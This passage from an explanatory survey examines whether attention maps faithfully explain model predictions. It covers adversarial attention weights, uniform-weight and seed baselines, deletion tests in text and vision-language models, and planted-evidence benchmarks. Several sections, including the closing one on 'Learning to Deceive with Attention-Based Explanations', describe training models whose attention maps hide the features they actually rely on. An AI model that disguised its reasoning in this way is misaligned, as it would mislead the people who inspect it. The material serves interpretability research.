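They also proposed four tests of their own, using recurrent classifiers like Jain and Wallace's.

### Models trained with uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a task needs attention by training models in which every position always has the same weight. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

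| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Hospital records (anaemia) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film reviews, one sentence | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| News articles (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention hardly helped on the last three. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped the news articles and newsgroup posts from their other tests. They kept the one-sentence reviews as a borderline case. In their view, scrambling weights that were never useful without changing the output is not evidence against attention maps.

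A model can rely on its attention weights even when the task can be solved without attention. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared training a model with uniform weights to making the weights uniform after ordinary training. On full-length film reviews, the model trained with uniform weights was only 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model, but making the ordinary model's weights uniform after training lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points. For news articles, the drops were 0.1 and 0.7 points, so that dataset is a poor test case either way. The newsgroup posts are less clear, because Tutek and Šnajder's ordinary model lost 9.8 points there when they made its weights uniform after training. Someone who wants to explain an existing model should replace the weights in that model, since a second model trained without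 attention may have learned to solve the task differently.

### Different random seeds

Training starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points and compared their attention weights with those of the original model. This gave them a baseline for how much two maps can differ when nobody has tried to make them differ.

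The maps for one-sentence reviews were surprisingly stable across training runs. For hospital records that the model labelled as not diabetic, ordinary retraining produced very different maps, which makes Jain and Wallace's adversarial maps for those records less impressive.

Maps that vary between training runs can still be faithful. One model might have learned to rely on "brilliant" and another on "moving", and each map could be accurate about its own model. But because of this variation, one model's map can't be treated as a fact about the task, or about every model with the same architecture. If a paper prints a map from a single training run, retraining could easily produce a different one.

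### An adversary trained as a whole

To meet their own objection that weights are not free, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to give the original model's answers with different attention weights. For each text, the new model $a$ tries to minimise

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original model and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. A larger $\lambda$ gives more reward for changing the map. One set of parameters has to work for every text, so this adversary has much less freedom than a separate search for each one.

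The table gives some of the results, averaged over the test texts. The rows with $\lambda = 0$ show models trained only to copy the original model's answers.

| Task | $\lambda$ | Distance between maps (JSD) | Distance between outputs (TVD) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full length | 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
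| Film reviews, full length | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
| Diabetes | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 |

For film reviews, raising the distance between the maps from 0.043 to 0.405 added only 0.003 to the distance between the outputs. The maps could become almost as different as possible before accuracy dropped noticeably. For diabetes, moderate changes also did little harm, but larger ones reduced the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690 or lower. For the one-sentence reviews, the maps could change almost without limit without making the predictions worse.

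Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think the separate searches considerably exaggerated how easy. They illustrate the difference with a review praising "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1. All three versions gave the review a positive score above 0.998.

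Wen and colleagues repeated the training on seven classification datasets and got similar results. On AG News, for example, the distance between the maps was 0.664 with a TVD of only 0.009. But the method failed to produce different maps for question answering or inference. They also found that the adversarial models still gave their largest weights to the hidden states that revealed most about the output, nearly as consistently as ordinary models.

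A trained adversary is a second model with its own encoder and its own map. The encoder may store the useful information at different positions, and the map may be a fair guide to where that information is. Jain and Wallace used one model but replaced its attention weights with ones it would not compute. Neither experiment produced two different maps that the same model would compute for the same text. Together they show the weaker point that a reader cannot predict the map from a correct answer and a good accuracy score, which still matters for printed examples.

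### Weights as guides for a simpler model

The fourth test checks whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter used a simpler classifier that processes each word separately, like Jain and Wallace's averaging model. They forced it to average the words with weights taken from elsewhere, in both training and testing.

| Source of the weights | Film reviews, full length | Film reviews, one sentence | Diabetes | Anaemia |
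|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Trained adversary ($\lambda = 0.001$) | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simpler model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversary's weights, which for both kinds of film review were worse than uniform weights. The anaemia records are an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to the data. Most of the records are positive, and positive records tend to contain a few words that indicate the class. The adversary's weights were also closer to the original weights for these records than for the other datasets.

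The test is good evidence that attention weights learned in ordinary training carry some information about which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence about what the recurrent model itself used, because its attention weights could be high on helpful words even if the model took its answer from information that the encoder had spread across the whole text.

The weights might also encode the recurrent model's prediction. That model processes the whole review before computing them, so it could in principle put its weight on "the" in every positive review and on "a" in every negative one. The simpler model would then learn to classify well from a meaningless map. Bibal and colleagues describe work on a similar effect, in which uninformative tokens added to every document can attract attention and indicate a class. Nobody has shown that this happened in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment,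 but the F1 scores alone can't rule it out.

The adversary's results also support Jain and Wallace in one respect. On full-length reviews, the adversarial model had an F1 score of 0.905, while the word-by-word model scored only 0.700 with the same weights. The adversarial model must have obtained most of its accuracy from information its hidden states contained about other words. A reader who took its attention map as a list of the words it relied on would be misled, and a test of accuracy would show nothing unusual.

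### Which premises survive

The argument from alternative weights to "attention is not explanation" needs several premises:

- Very different weights often leave the output almost unchanged.
- If a map explains an output, moving the weights to very different words should change that output.
- The alternative weights are as good an explanation of the output as the model's own.
- An output cannot have two such different explanations.

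The finding that replacing the attention weights often leaves the output the same still holds for recurrent models that classify a single text. Both sides of the debate found replacement weights that had this effect, and later work confirmed that shuffling the weights changes these models' predictions very little. The diabetes records show that the finding doesn't hold for every dataset, or even for every class.

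A text can contain more evidence than the model needs, so it is too strong to expect the output to change whenever the weights are replaced. In the three-word review, "brilliant" contributes 1.80 of the total of 1.85 under the original weights, and the fact that "moving" could have contributed as much doesn't change that. Naim and Asher make this point about film reviews, where several passages may each be enough for a favourable verdict. Jain and Wallace anticipated it, and think a model in that position should highlight all the plausible explanations, but they grant that others may accept a map that shows only a sufficient one. The objection therefore applies to a map presented as a list of necessary words, but not to one presented as a list of sufficient words.

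The alternative weights also don't necessarily explain the output equally well, because the model computed one set of weights and not the other. In the joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), Jain's side accepts that the attention model, not the individual heat-map, is the right thing to examine, but asks why papers then show heat-maps for a handful of examples. This is a fair challenge to case studies, because if a map makes sense only together with the network that computed it, a printed map leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

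The demand for a unique explanation also fails, because an event can have several causes. The talk again includes a good answer from Jain's side, who agree that several causes can be valid but ask whether attention identifies the one the model used.

Answering that requires knowing why two hidden states are interchangeable. "Brilliant" and "moving" might each supply their own evidence, in which case a map that highlights either word shows real evidence. Or the encoder might have copied the evidence from one word into the states at many positions. "Was" says nothing about the quality of a film, so its hidden state in the "waste" review almost certainly took its negative content from other words. The state at "waste" may also have taken some of its content from other words, but one can't tell how much from its attention weight. Replacing the weights can't distinguish these cases because it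 never changes the words. Jain and Wallace found that their simpler models, which don't mix information between positions, behaved better when they replaced the weights, which suggests that mixing was a large part of the problem.

The remaining conclusion is narrower than the title "Attention is not Explanation". For many texts, the output does not depend on where the attention weights fall, so the map and the answer together don't show that the model needed the highlighted words.

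By 2023 the two sides nearly agreed on this. In a blog post before their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter had questioned the use of rank correlation, but in the paper they accepted the correlation results and confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks. In their talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agree that plausible and faithful explanations need separate evaluation, and that attention in recurrent networks can be faithful under some conditions, depending on the dataset and the model. They still offer two interpretations of the trained adversaries. One is that where the outputs change quickly as the maps move apart, attention is hard to manipulate and so a better candidate for a faithful explanation. The other is that the changes in output are small anyway and that maps vary a lot between random seeds.

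### Tasks with a second text

Most of these experiments used classifiers that read one text. Vashishth and colleagues also replaced the weights in recurrent models that compare two texts or translate. The table gives accuracy, or BLEU for translation, and the change in points after each replacement.

| Task | Original weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
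|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| News articles | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

They argue that attention over a single text only acts as a gate, turning the signal at each position up or down, so its weights don't reflect the model's reasoning. They conclude that attention does reflect the model's reasoning in the other tasks.

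The design of the models explains much of these large drops. In the inference model, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence affects the answer only by changing the weights. With uniform weights, the second sentence has no effect on the answer, and accuracy falls to about 33%, the same as guessing among three labels. The result proves that the weights carry essential information, but not that the highlighted words supplied the evidence, since the hidden states of these models also mix in information from neighbouring words.

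Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. For each of two tasks, they used 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. After shuffling, the annotators found the highlighted words meaningful in only 12% of film reviews, but the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly. For questions about short stories, the annotators found the shuffled highlights meaningful in 22% of examples, and the model answered only 24% of the questions correctly, down from 98% with the original weights. For film reviews, then, whether the map looks sensible has little bearing on whether the model is right.

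Some researchers have tried to train models to depend on their attention weights. Bibal and colleagues describe a translation system by Moradi and colleagues that is penalised during training if its output stays the same when the weights are changed, for example by shuffling them or making them uniform. They report that the method makes attention more faithful and improves the system's performance. But a model trained to pass this test will tend to pass it, so checking its maps requires a different test, such as changing the source words.

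### Replacing weights in transformers

The experiment is harder to define for a transformer. In Jain and Wallace's classifiers, attention is almost the last step, so one can replace the weights while everything before them stays the same. In a transformer, new weights in one layer change the hidden states that the next layer receives, which changes that layer's weights too. A researcher has to either let the later weights change or hold them fixed, and the two choices test different claims.

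Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers of BERT and of a translation transformer. Performance fell substantially, even on tasks with a single input text. In translation, shuffling did the most damage in the decoder's first layer and in the attention between encoder and decoder, where it almost cut off the flow of information from the source sentence. So the low sensitivity of the 2019 classifiers does not carry over to transformers in general. But disrupting several layers at once is a drastic change, so the result is weak evidence about whether any one head's map is an accurate explanation.

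Brunner and colleagues give a mathematical form of the argument. They prove that for long inputs, infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same output from a head, so nothing later in the model changes either. This is a stricter condition than a nearly unchanged answer. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the alternatives look different on a map. Every alternative has to lower some weights and raise others, and a weight already close to zero can't go much lower. When a few positions have nearly all the attention, the possible changes may be too small to see.

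Bhardwaj and colleagues objected, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, that a head may be unable to compute such weights. They also proposed a way to make the weights unique for longer inputs, by giving each head value vectors as long as the token vectors (in the original transformer, 512 entries instead of 64) and adding up the heads' outputs. In tests on ten text classification datasets, greater uniqueness did not reduce performance. This solves only part of the problem, because a unique set of weights can still belong to hidden states that mix many words.

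Naim and Asher argue that different-looking weights may share a common core. They removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the weighted average of the hidden states, both for Wiegreffe and Pinter's original models and for the trained adversaries, and describe the remaining differences as negligible. One reason to doubt this is that their theorem applies when two sets of weights give the same average of the same hidden states, but an adversary only has to give the same answer. Their method also leaves weights unchanged when no other weights give the same average, which should usually be the case for one-sentence reviews, since these have about 19 words and hidden states with at least 128 entries. By another measure in the paper's appendix, the distances between the remaining weights ranged from 0.15 to 0.70 across four datasets, far more than the distances between the predictions.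 The experiments used recurrent classifiers, so the extension to transformers is still a prediction.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) produced adversarial maps for transformers by training models that included BERT. The number of maps is a bigger practical obstacle. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and 40 heads has about 160,000 attention patterns for an input of 100 tokens. They still consider attention important for understanding how transformers work in general, but they no longer find it very useful for explaining individual answers.

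## Removing what the map highlights

A deletion test removes the words a map highlights and measures how the output changes. Replacing the attention weights leaves those words in place, so it can't show whether the output depends on them. If a classifier relied on "waste" to call a film review negative, deleting that word should lower its confidence in that answer, and by more than deleting some other word would.

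### The procedure

The test needs a model, a map and a number $k$ of items to remove, fixed in advance. It then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the full input $x$ and record the probability $m(x)_j$ of its answer $j$.
2. Remove the $k$ items that the map ranks highest and record the probability of the same answer.
3. Put them back, remove $k$ items at random instead, and average the result over several random draws.
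4. Compare the two drops in probability over many inputs.

DeYoung and colleagues call the drop in step 2 comprehensiveness. They pair it with sufficiency, for which one keeps only the highlighted part $r$ and removes everything else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the model misses the highlighted part, and low sufficiency, because the highlighted part alone supports nearly the same answer. (The name is confusing, since a low sufficiency score means that the highlighted part is sufficient.)

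The two scores can favour different words. Suppose a classifier gives "not a bad film, great songs" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and that removing or isolating single words has these invented effects:

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Probability with nothing else | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| great | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

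A map that highlights "not" scores better on comprehensiveness, while one that highlights "great" scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this kind of reversal is possible. Both scores also apply to a set of words, so a researcher has to turn the attention weights into a set, usually by taking the words with the $k$ highest weights. With $k = 2$, a map with weights of 0.90 and 0.05 on its top two words gets the same score as one with 0.50 and 0.45 on the same words.

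The random control in step 3 matters because almost any damage to an input can disturb a model. The earlier study of sharp and diffuse maps had no such control.

### Removing attended states from text classifiers

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran a deletion test inside the model, independently of Jain and Wallace's paper of the same year. They set the attention weights of some hidden states to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one again, and reran only the output layer. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the hidden states would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

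This test is easier to pass than a test on words, because it leaves out everything the encoder does before the attention step. But if attention can't correctly rank the hidden states it applies to directly, there is little reason to trust its ranking of words.

Serrano and Smith used four datasets, one with questions sorted into ten topics and three with reviews sorted by rating. Half of their models computed attention over all the words in a text. The other half computed it over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences, and for these models they tested only the weights on sentences. For each dataset, they built both designs with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that mixes only close neighbours, and with no encoder. This made 24 models, 16 of them with encoders.

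The first test compared the effect of removing the most attended item with that of removing another item chosen at random. Removing the most attended item nearly always changed the output distribution more, and in most of the exceptions the two attention weights were close. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4.

In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the most attended sentence changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. In 8% to 12% of texts, removing that sentence changed the class but removing a randomly chosen one did not. The reverse happened in 1% to 3%. The attention ranking therefore contains some information about which sentences affect the prediction, but most predictions stayed the same without the sentence that a map would colour most strongly. Serrano and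 Smith found this surprising because these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

A stable decision doesn't show that the removed item was unimportant. In the earlier review "brilliant, moving, overlong", "brilliant" had a weight of 0.90 and supplied 1.80 of the total score of 1.85. After its weight goes to zero, the rescaled weights on the other two words are 0.5 each, so the total is

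$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$$

The probability of "positive" falls from 0.86 to 0.62, so the model's prediction stays the same. But rescaling has raised the weight on "moving" from 0.05 to 0.5. The test therefore measures what the model would predict if the remaining words had all of the attention, not how much "brilliant" contributed to the original prediction.

Serrano and Smith also removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ideally, the comparison would be with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but finding that set means trying every combination. Ten sentences have 1,023 combinations, and a hundred words have about $10^{30}$. Serrano and Smith therefore compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient of the decision score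 with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

The attention ranking often did better than random order but much worse than the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking changed the model's decision with fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

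Part of the gradient's advantage probably comes from its sign, as it did in the violation test, because ranking by gradient puts items that count against the decision last. The gradient also suits this test because it estimates the effect of changing the same quantity the test changes. Serrano and Smith use the gradient only to show that smaller sets exist and that ranking by attention doesn't find them, and they don't treat its ranking as the true one.

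How much had to be removed before the decision changed depended heavily on the encoder. When a recurrent encoder fed attention over whole texts, the researchers often had to remove a very large share of the hidden states, and for some models and rankings the typical text kept its label until nearly all of them were gone. Decisions changed after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder, and after fewer still with no encoder. With no encoder, attention also ranked the items about as well as the gradients did, or better. Context mixing is again the likely reason. When the evidence is spread over hundreds of positions, even a perfect ranking is a poor explanation because it has to list them all.

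### Two image results that seem to disagree

In vision-language models, researchers usually delete parts of the picture itself. Two 2026 papers did this with maps from Qwen3-VL models and got very different results for attention.

*AnswerMap* (2026) makes maps without looking inside the model. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows the model each band on its own, and asks whether the band contains what the question is about. The score of each of the 64 cells is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by that for its column, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

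For the deletion test, the researchers took questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly, covered the map's eight highest-scoring cells in grey, and asked them again. They repeated this with the eight highest-scoring cells from several other maps and with eight random cells. TextVQA asks about text that appears in photographs, and GQA asks about objects and their relations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed.

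| Cells removed | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion (greying one cell at a time) | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On TextVQA, the cells with the most attention mattered more than twice as much as random ones, though far less than the cells that AnswerMap found. On GQA, attention did no better than random selection. Blurring the cells instead of greying them hardly changed the TextVQA results.

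The ratio to random removal depends on how the random cells are drawn. The 8.2% figure comes from drawing them anywhere in the image. It fell to 3.3% when they were drawn only from cells that none of the methods had highlighted, which would make attention look more than five times as good as chance. Drawing uniformly from the whole image is the fairer control, because a random map would sometimes highlight the evidence too.

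In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) built a system based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking that writes down a point to check in the image. An added module with about 7 million parameters then attends to the image and returns 32 vectors, which the model uses to continue its reasoning. The map shows this module's attention weights.

The map was tested on V* Bench, a set of questions about fine visual details and the relative positions of objects. Accuracy was 83.8% on the full images, 77.7% with random regions masked, and 36.5% with the same number of highest-attention regions masked.

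These figures are shares of all questions, while the AnswerMap figures are shares of the questions the model had answered correctly. Dividing the drops by 83.8 puts them on roughly the same scale. Masking the attended regions reduced the number of correct answers from Zhu and colleagues' model by 56%, and masking random regions reduced it by 7%. Their map therefore did about as well on V* Bench as AnswerMap did on TextVQA, and the random controls gave similar results, while ordinary attention did much worse.

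How each map was made can explain much of this. The attention weights in the AnswerMap study come from one layer of a general-purpose model that was not trained to highlight evidence. The researchers chose the layer whose map best matched where the model pointed when asked to locate an object. They did not try to remove attention sinks, which they blame for attention's poor results. Cleaning the maps might have helped, since in other models it often moved the brightest patch onto the relevant object.

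Zhu and colleagues trained their module to extract evidence for the answer. In the last stage of training, a correct answer also earned a small bonus if the module's map resembled one from SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The total reward was

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.1 \cdot R_{\text{correct}} \cdot e^{-\text{KL}(A_{\text{SigLIP}} \,\parallel\, A_{\text{module}})}$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the exponential is 1 when the two maps are identical. A good deletion score for these weights says very little about attention in models trained in the usual way.

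The results also depend on the task. A question about a small detail often has all its evidence in one place, so masking the cells a good map highlights will remove it, while random masking usually won't. Questions about objects and relations can draw on more of the picture, and on GQA, masking even the cells AnswerMap highlighted changed only 22.4% of answers. Zhu and colleagues also don't say how many regions they masked, so it's unclear how demanding their test was.

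The masking result shows that the highlighted regions contained evidence the system needed. It doesn't show that the evidence reached the answer through the added module, because the main model also sees the image directly and the mask hides the regions from both. SigLIP's map might also have located the needed evidence just as well. Repeating the test with SigLIP's map, or masking the regions only for the module, would help settle this.

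Each paper tests its own method. AnswerMap is meant to outperform attention, while Zhu and colleagues want the attention in their system to look good. These aims can affect the choice of datasets, layers and baselines even if neither paper is biased. AnswerMap's lead over attention is large, but its lead over occlusion was less than one percentage point on three larger or different models, so the particular method matters less than it appears from the headline figures.

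### Rankings made by removal

Occlusion probably has the same advantage in these tests that SPES had in the speech study, because it ranks cells by greying them out and the tests also grey them out.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) examined which steps in a model's written reasoning influenced the later ones. Their method, AttriCoT, removes each earlier step in turn and measures how much less probable the later steps become. To test a ranking, they removed the highest-ranked steps, up to 20% of the earlier steps, and computed the area under the curve of lost log-probability, where a larger area means a better ranking.

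On the GSM8K maths problems, AttriCoT scored between 139 and 231 for four reasoning models. The better version of an existing method that also masks sentences scored between 123 and 196. The two versions of an attention-based method that needs less compute scored between 56 and 111. This method sets attention weights to zero in a single layer and uses a small network to estimate the effect on the output, so its low scores could come from the small network as well as from the attention weights.

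Anyone who defines a step's importance as the effect of removing it has good reason to prefer AttriCoT's ranking. The test isn't entirely circular, because it removes several steps together while AttriCoT removes them separately. But the scores can't show that this is the right definition of importance. A large gap between attention-based and random removal is easier to interpret, because neither ranking comes from removing steps.

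### When one clue can replace another

Suppose a photograph shows a bakery's name on both a sign and an awning, and a model asked for the name reads the sign. If someone covers the sign, the model reads the awning and gives the same answer. A map that correctly highlights the sign therefore gets a comprehensiveness of zero, the same as a map that highlights the sky.

A low score can therefore mean that the model didn't use the highlighted part, or that it used that part but could have reached the same answer without it. A high score is more informative. Serrano and Smith think redundancy explains part of their results, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. *AnswerMap* also describes a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which vision-language models' answers often didn't depend on any single attended region.

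Running both tests helps because their results differ depending on whether two clues can replace each other or work only together. Two clues work only together when, for example, the question is which of two buildings is taller.

| | Remove one clue | Keep only that clue |
|---|---|---|
| Either clue is enough | The answer stays | The answer stays |
| The model needs both | The answer changes | The answer is lost |

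In the bakery picture, the sign does badly on comprehensiveness and well on sufficiency. AnswerMap applies the same idea by showing the model each band alone, so the awning can't hide the sign's importance.

Sufficiency tests have a similar weakness. A model gives some answer even to an empty input, and if that happens to be the right one, any highlighted part will seem sufficient. Serrano and Smith found that some of their texts kept the same label even after they had replaced all the hidden states with a vector of zeros, and they had to exclude these texts from the comparison of rankings. A sufficiency test should therefore include the scores for an empty input and for a random part of the same size as the highlighted one.

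One can also remove clues in combination. Wei and colleagues tried a version of AttriCoT that removes pairs of steps as well as single steps, with equal numbers of each. This raised its scores on GSM8K by less than 1%. They fit the results with a linear model, which adds up the effects of separate steps and so can't represent one step substituting for another. To capture such substitution, a method would need terms for pairs of steps, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the length of the text.

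Another option is to stop the model from shifting its attention to the second clue. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* distinguishes two ways of running a deletion test on a transformer. With dynamic routing, the model computes new attention weights for the damaged input, while with fixed routing it keeps the weights from the original run, so the output changes mainly because the content is missing. In the bakery example, fixed routing would leave most of the attention on the covered sign. Fixed routing comes closer to measuring what the model used in the original run, but it puts the network in a state it would not reach on its own.

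### Inputs unlike the training data

Removal can also change the output simply because the model was never trained on inputs such as pictures with grey squares or sentences with their adjectives missing.

In the AnswerMap study, Qwen3-VL-4B answered some TextVQA questions correctly even when the researchers greyed out the whole image, presumably by guessing from the question. On those questions, greying out only AnswerMap's eight cells still changed 22.0% of the answers, while greying out random cells changed 2.4%. The loss of necessary evidence can't explain these changes, because the model could answer without the image. It may have misread partly covered words. On questions for which the model did need the image, greying out AnswerMap's cells changed 57.4% of the answers, so most of the main result probably reflects missing evidence.

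Deletion can also leave information behind. If someone greys out exactly the pixels of a bicycle, the model may still name it from the outline. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists this among the known problems with deletion tests and summarises attempts to fix them. ROAR removes the highlighted parts from the data and trains a new model on what is left, so that the gaps no longer differ from what the model was trained on. A later method, ROAD, fills the gaps with plausible values instead, which makes their shape harder to detect. The paper's own method regenerates the input and uses random deletion of the same number of items as a check.

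Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the new model is not the one that produced the map and can learn to use clues that the original ignored. In the bakery example, a retrained model could learn to use awnings. ROAR therefore measures how much useful information only the highlighted parts contain, which depends on the data as much as on the model.

Steerling-8B, the model that Madsen and colleagues trained on masked text, avoids this. For each training text, their system draws a level $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability $t$. The training texts therefore range from almost unmasked to mostly masked, and the model learns to treat a mask as carrying no information.

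Madsen and colleagues think the approach can be used in later fine-tuning, but with weaker guarantees. Random masks also differ from the masks in a deletion test, which might hide all the praise in a review and nothing else. A model that has learned to handle missing words has also learned to use the remaining words more fully, so redundancy could be a bigger problem for it than for an ordinary model.

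### Keeping the amount of removal equal

Some researchers try to keep inputs more natural by removing words at random according to their scores, instead of cutting out everything above a threshold. In this soft version of the test, each word stays with a probability equal to its importance score $s_i$, and the model receives a vector of zeros in place of the others. To test comprehensiveness, one reverses the probabilities, so that high-scoring words are likely to go. The scores are

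$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the distance between the model's original output distribution and its output distribution on a damaged text, and $\Delta_0$ is the distance when every word is removed. Higher is better for both scores.

The flaw is that a method with larger scores keeps more words, since the expected number kept is the sum of the $s_i$. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measured this effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Attention from the last layer kept 17 words on average, while random scores kept 80, so random scores got a higher soft sufficiency (0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention). Taken at face value, these results would mean that random highlights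 explain the model better than attention does.

The paper's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

If three words have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected number of words kept is 1.4. With $\alpha = 2$, the scores become 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, and the expected number falls to 0.98, or about a third of the words. The ranking of the words by score stays the same. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

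They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. With the amounts equal, attention beat random scores on sufficiency, averaging 0.493 against 0.427 for Llama and 0.461 against 0.365 for Mistral. Comprehensiveness was almost the same, at 0.768 against 0.779 for Llama and 0.507 against 0.499 for Mistral. The highest-scoring words on an attention map thus helped these models keep their answers, but removing them did about as much damage as removing random words. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but other causes are possible. Here too the researchers were testing their own work, and a method they proposed in the same paper had the best average comprehensiveness.

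The same number of words may not carry the same amount of information, since one method may pick commas and another adjectives. The test should detect that difference in quality. The vectors of zeros are a more serious problem because, as the paper acknowledges, they are still unlike ordinary text. Most of the methods also beat random scores only when the target share $\pi$ was above about one half. The results don't show whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

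## Testing maps on models whose evidence is known

A deletion test can't distinguish a word that a model ignored from one that it used but didn't need, and an importance score may itself be unfaithful. Both problems arise because nobody knows what the model used. Researchers can avoid them by building a task in which only certain items reveal the answer. A model that answers well must have used those items, so a map that gives them little weight will mislead anyone who reads it as a list of the evidence.

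### Planting the evidence

Adding a clue that always goes with the right answer doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, because the model may do just as well without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The test's designers expected a correct map to highlight only the background. But Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these pictures could do well using the background, the animal, or both, so there was no single right map.

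Their solution is to spoil the original evidence first. In a task with two labels, they keep each example's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then alter the input to match the new label. A model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.8$ the limit is 80%, and with $r = 0.5$ the model can only guess. If it guesses on 1,000 test examples, its chance of getting at least 60% right is less than one in a billion, so a much higher accuracy leaves no real doubt that the model used the planted items.

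The planted evidence can include the absence of a feature. Suppose one class of images has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. A model could recognise the second class by the empty space at the top, so a fair test has to count both places as evidence.

High accuracy proves that the model uses the planted items in general, but if an input contains several of them, accuracy doesn't show which ones mattered for that input.

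### Training attention away from gender words

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues tested whether a model can rely on certain words while its attention map hides them. They used four classification tasks:

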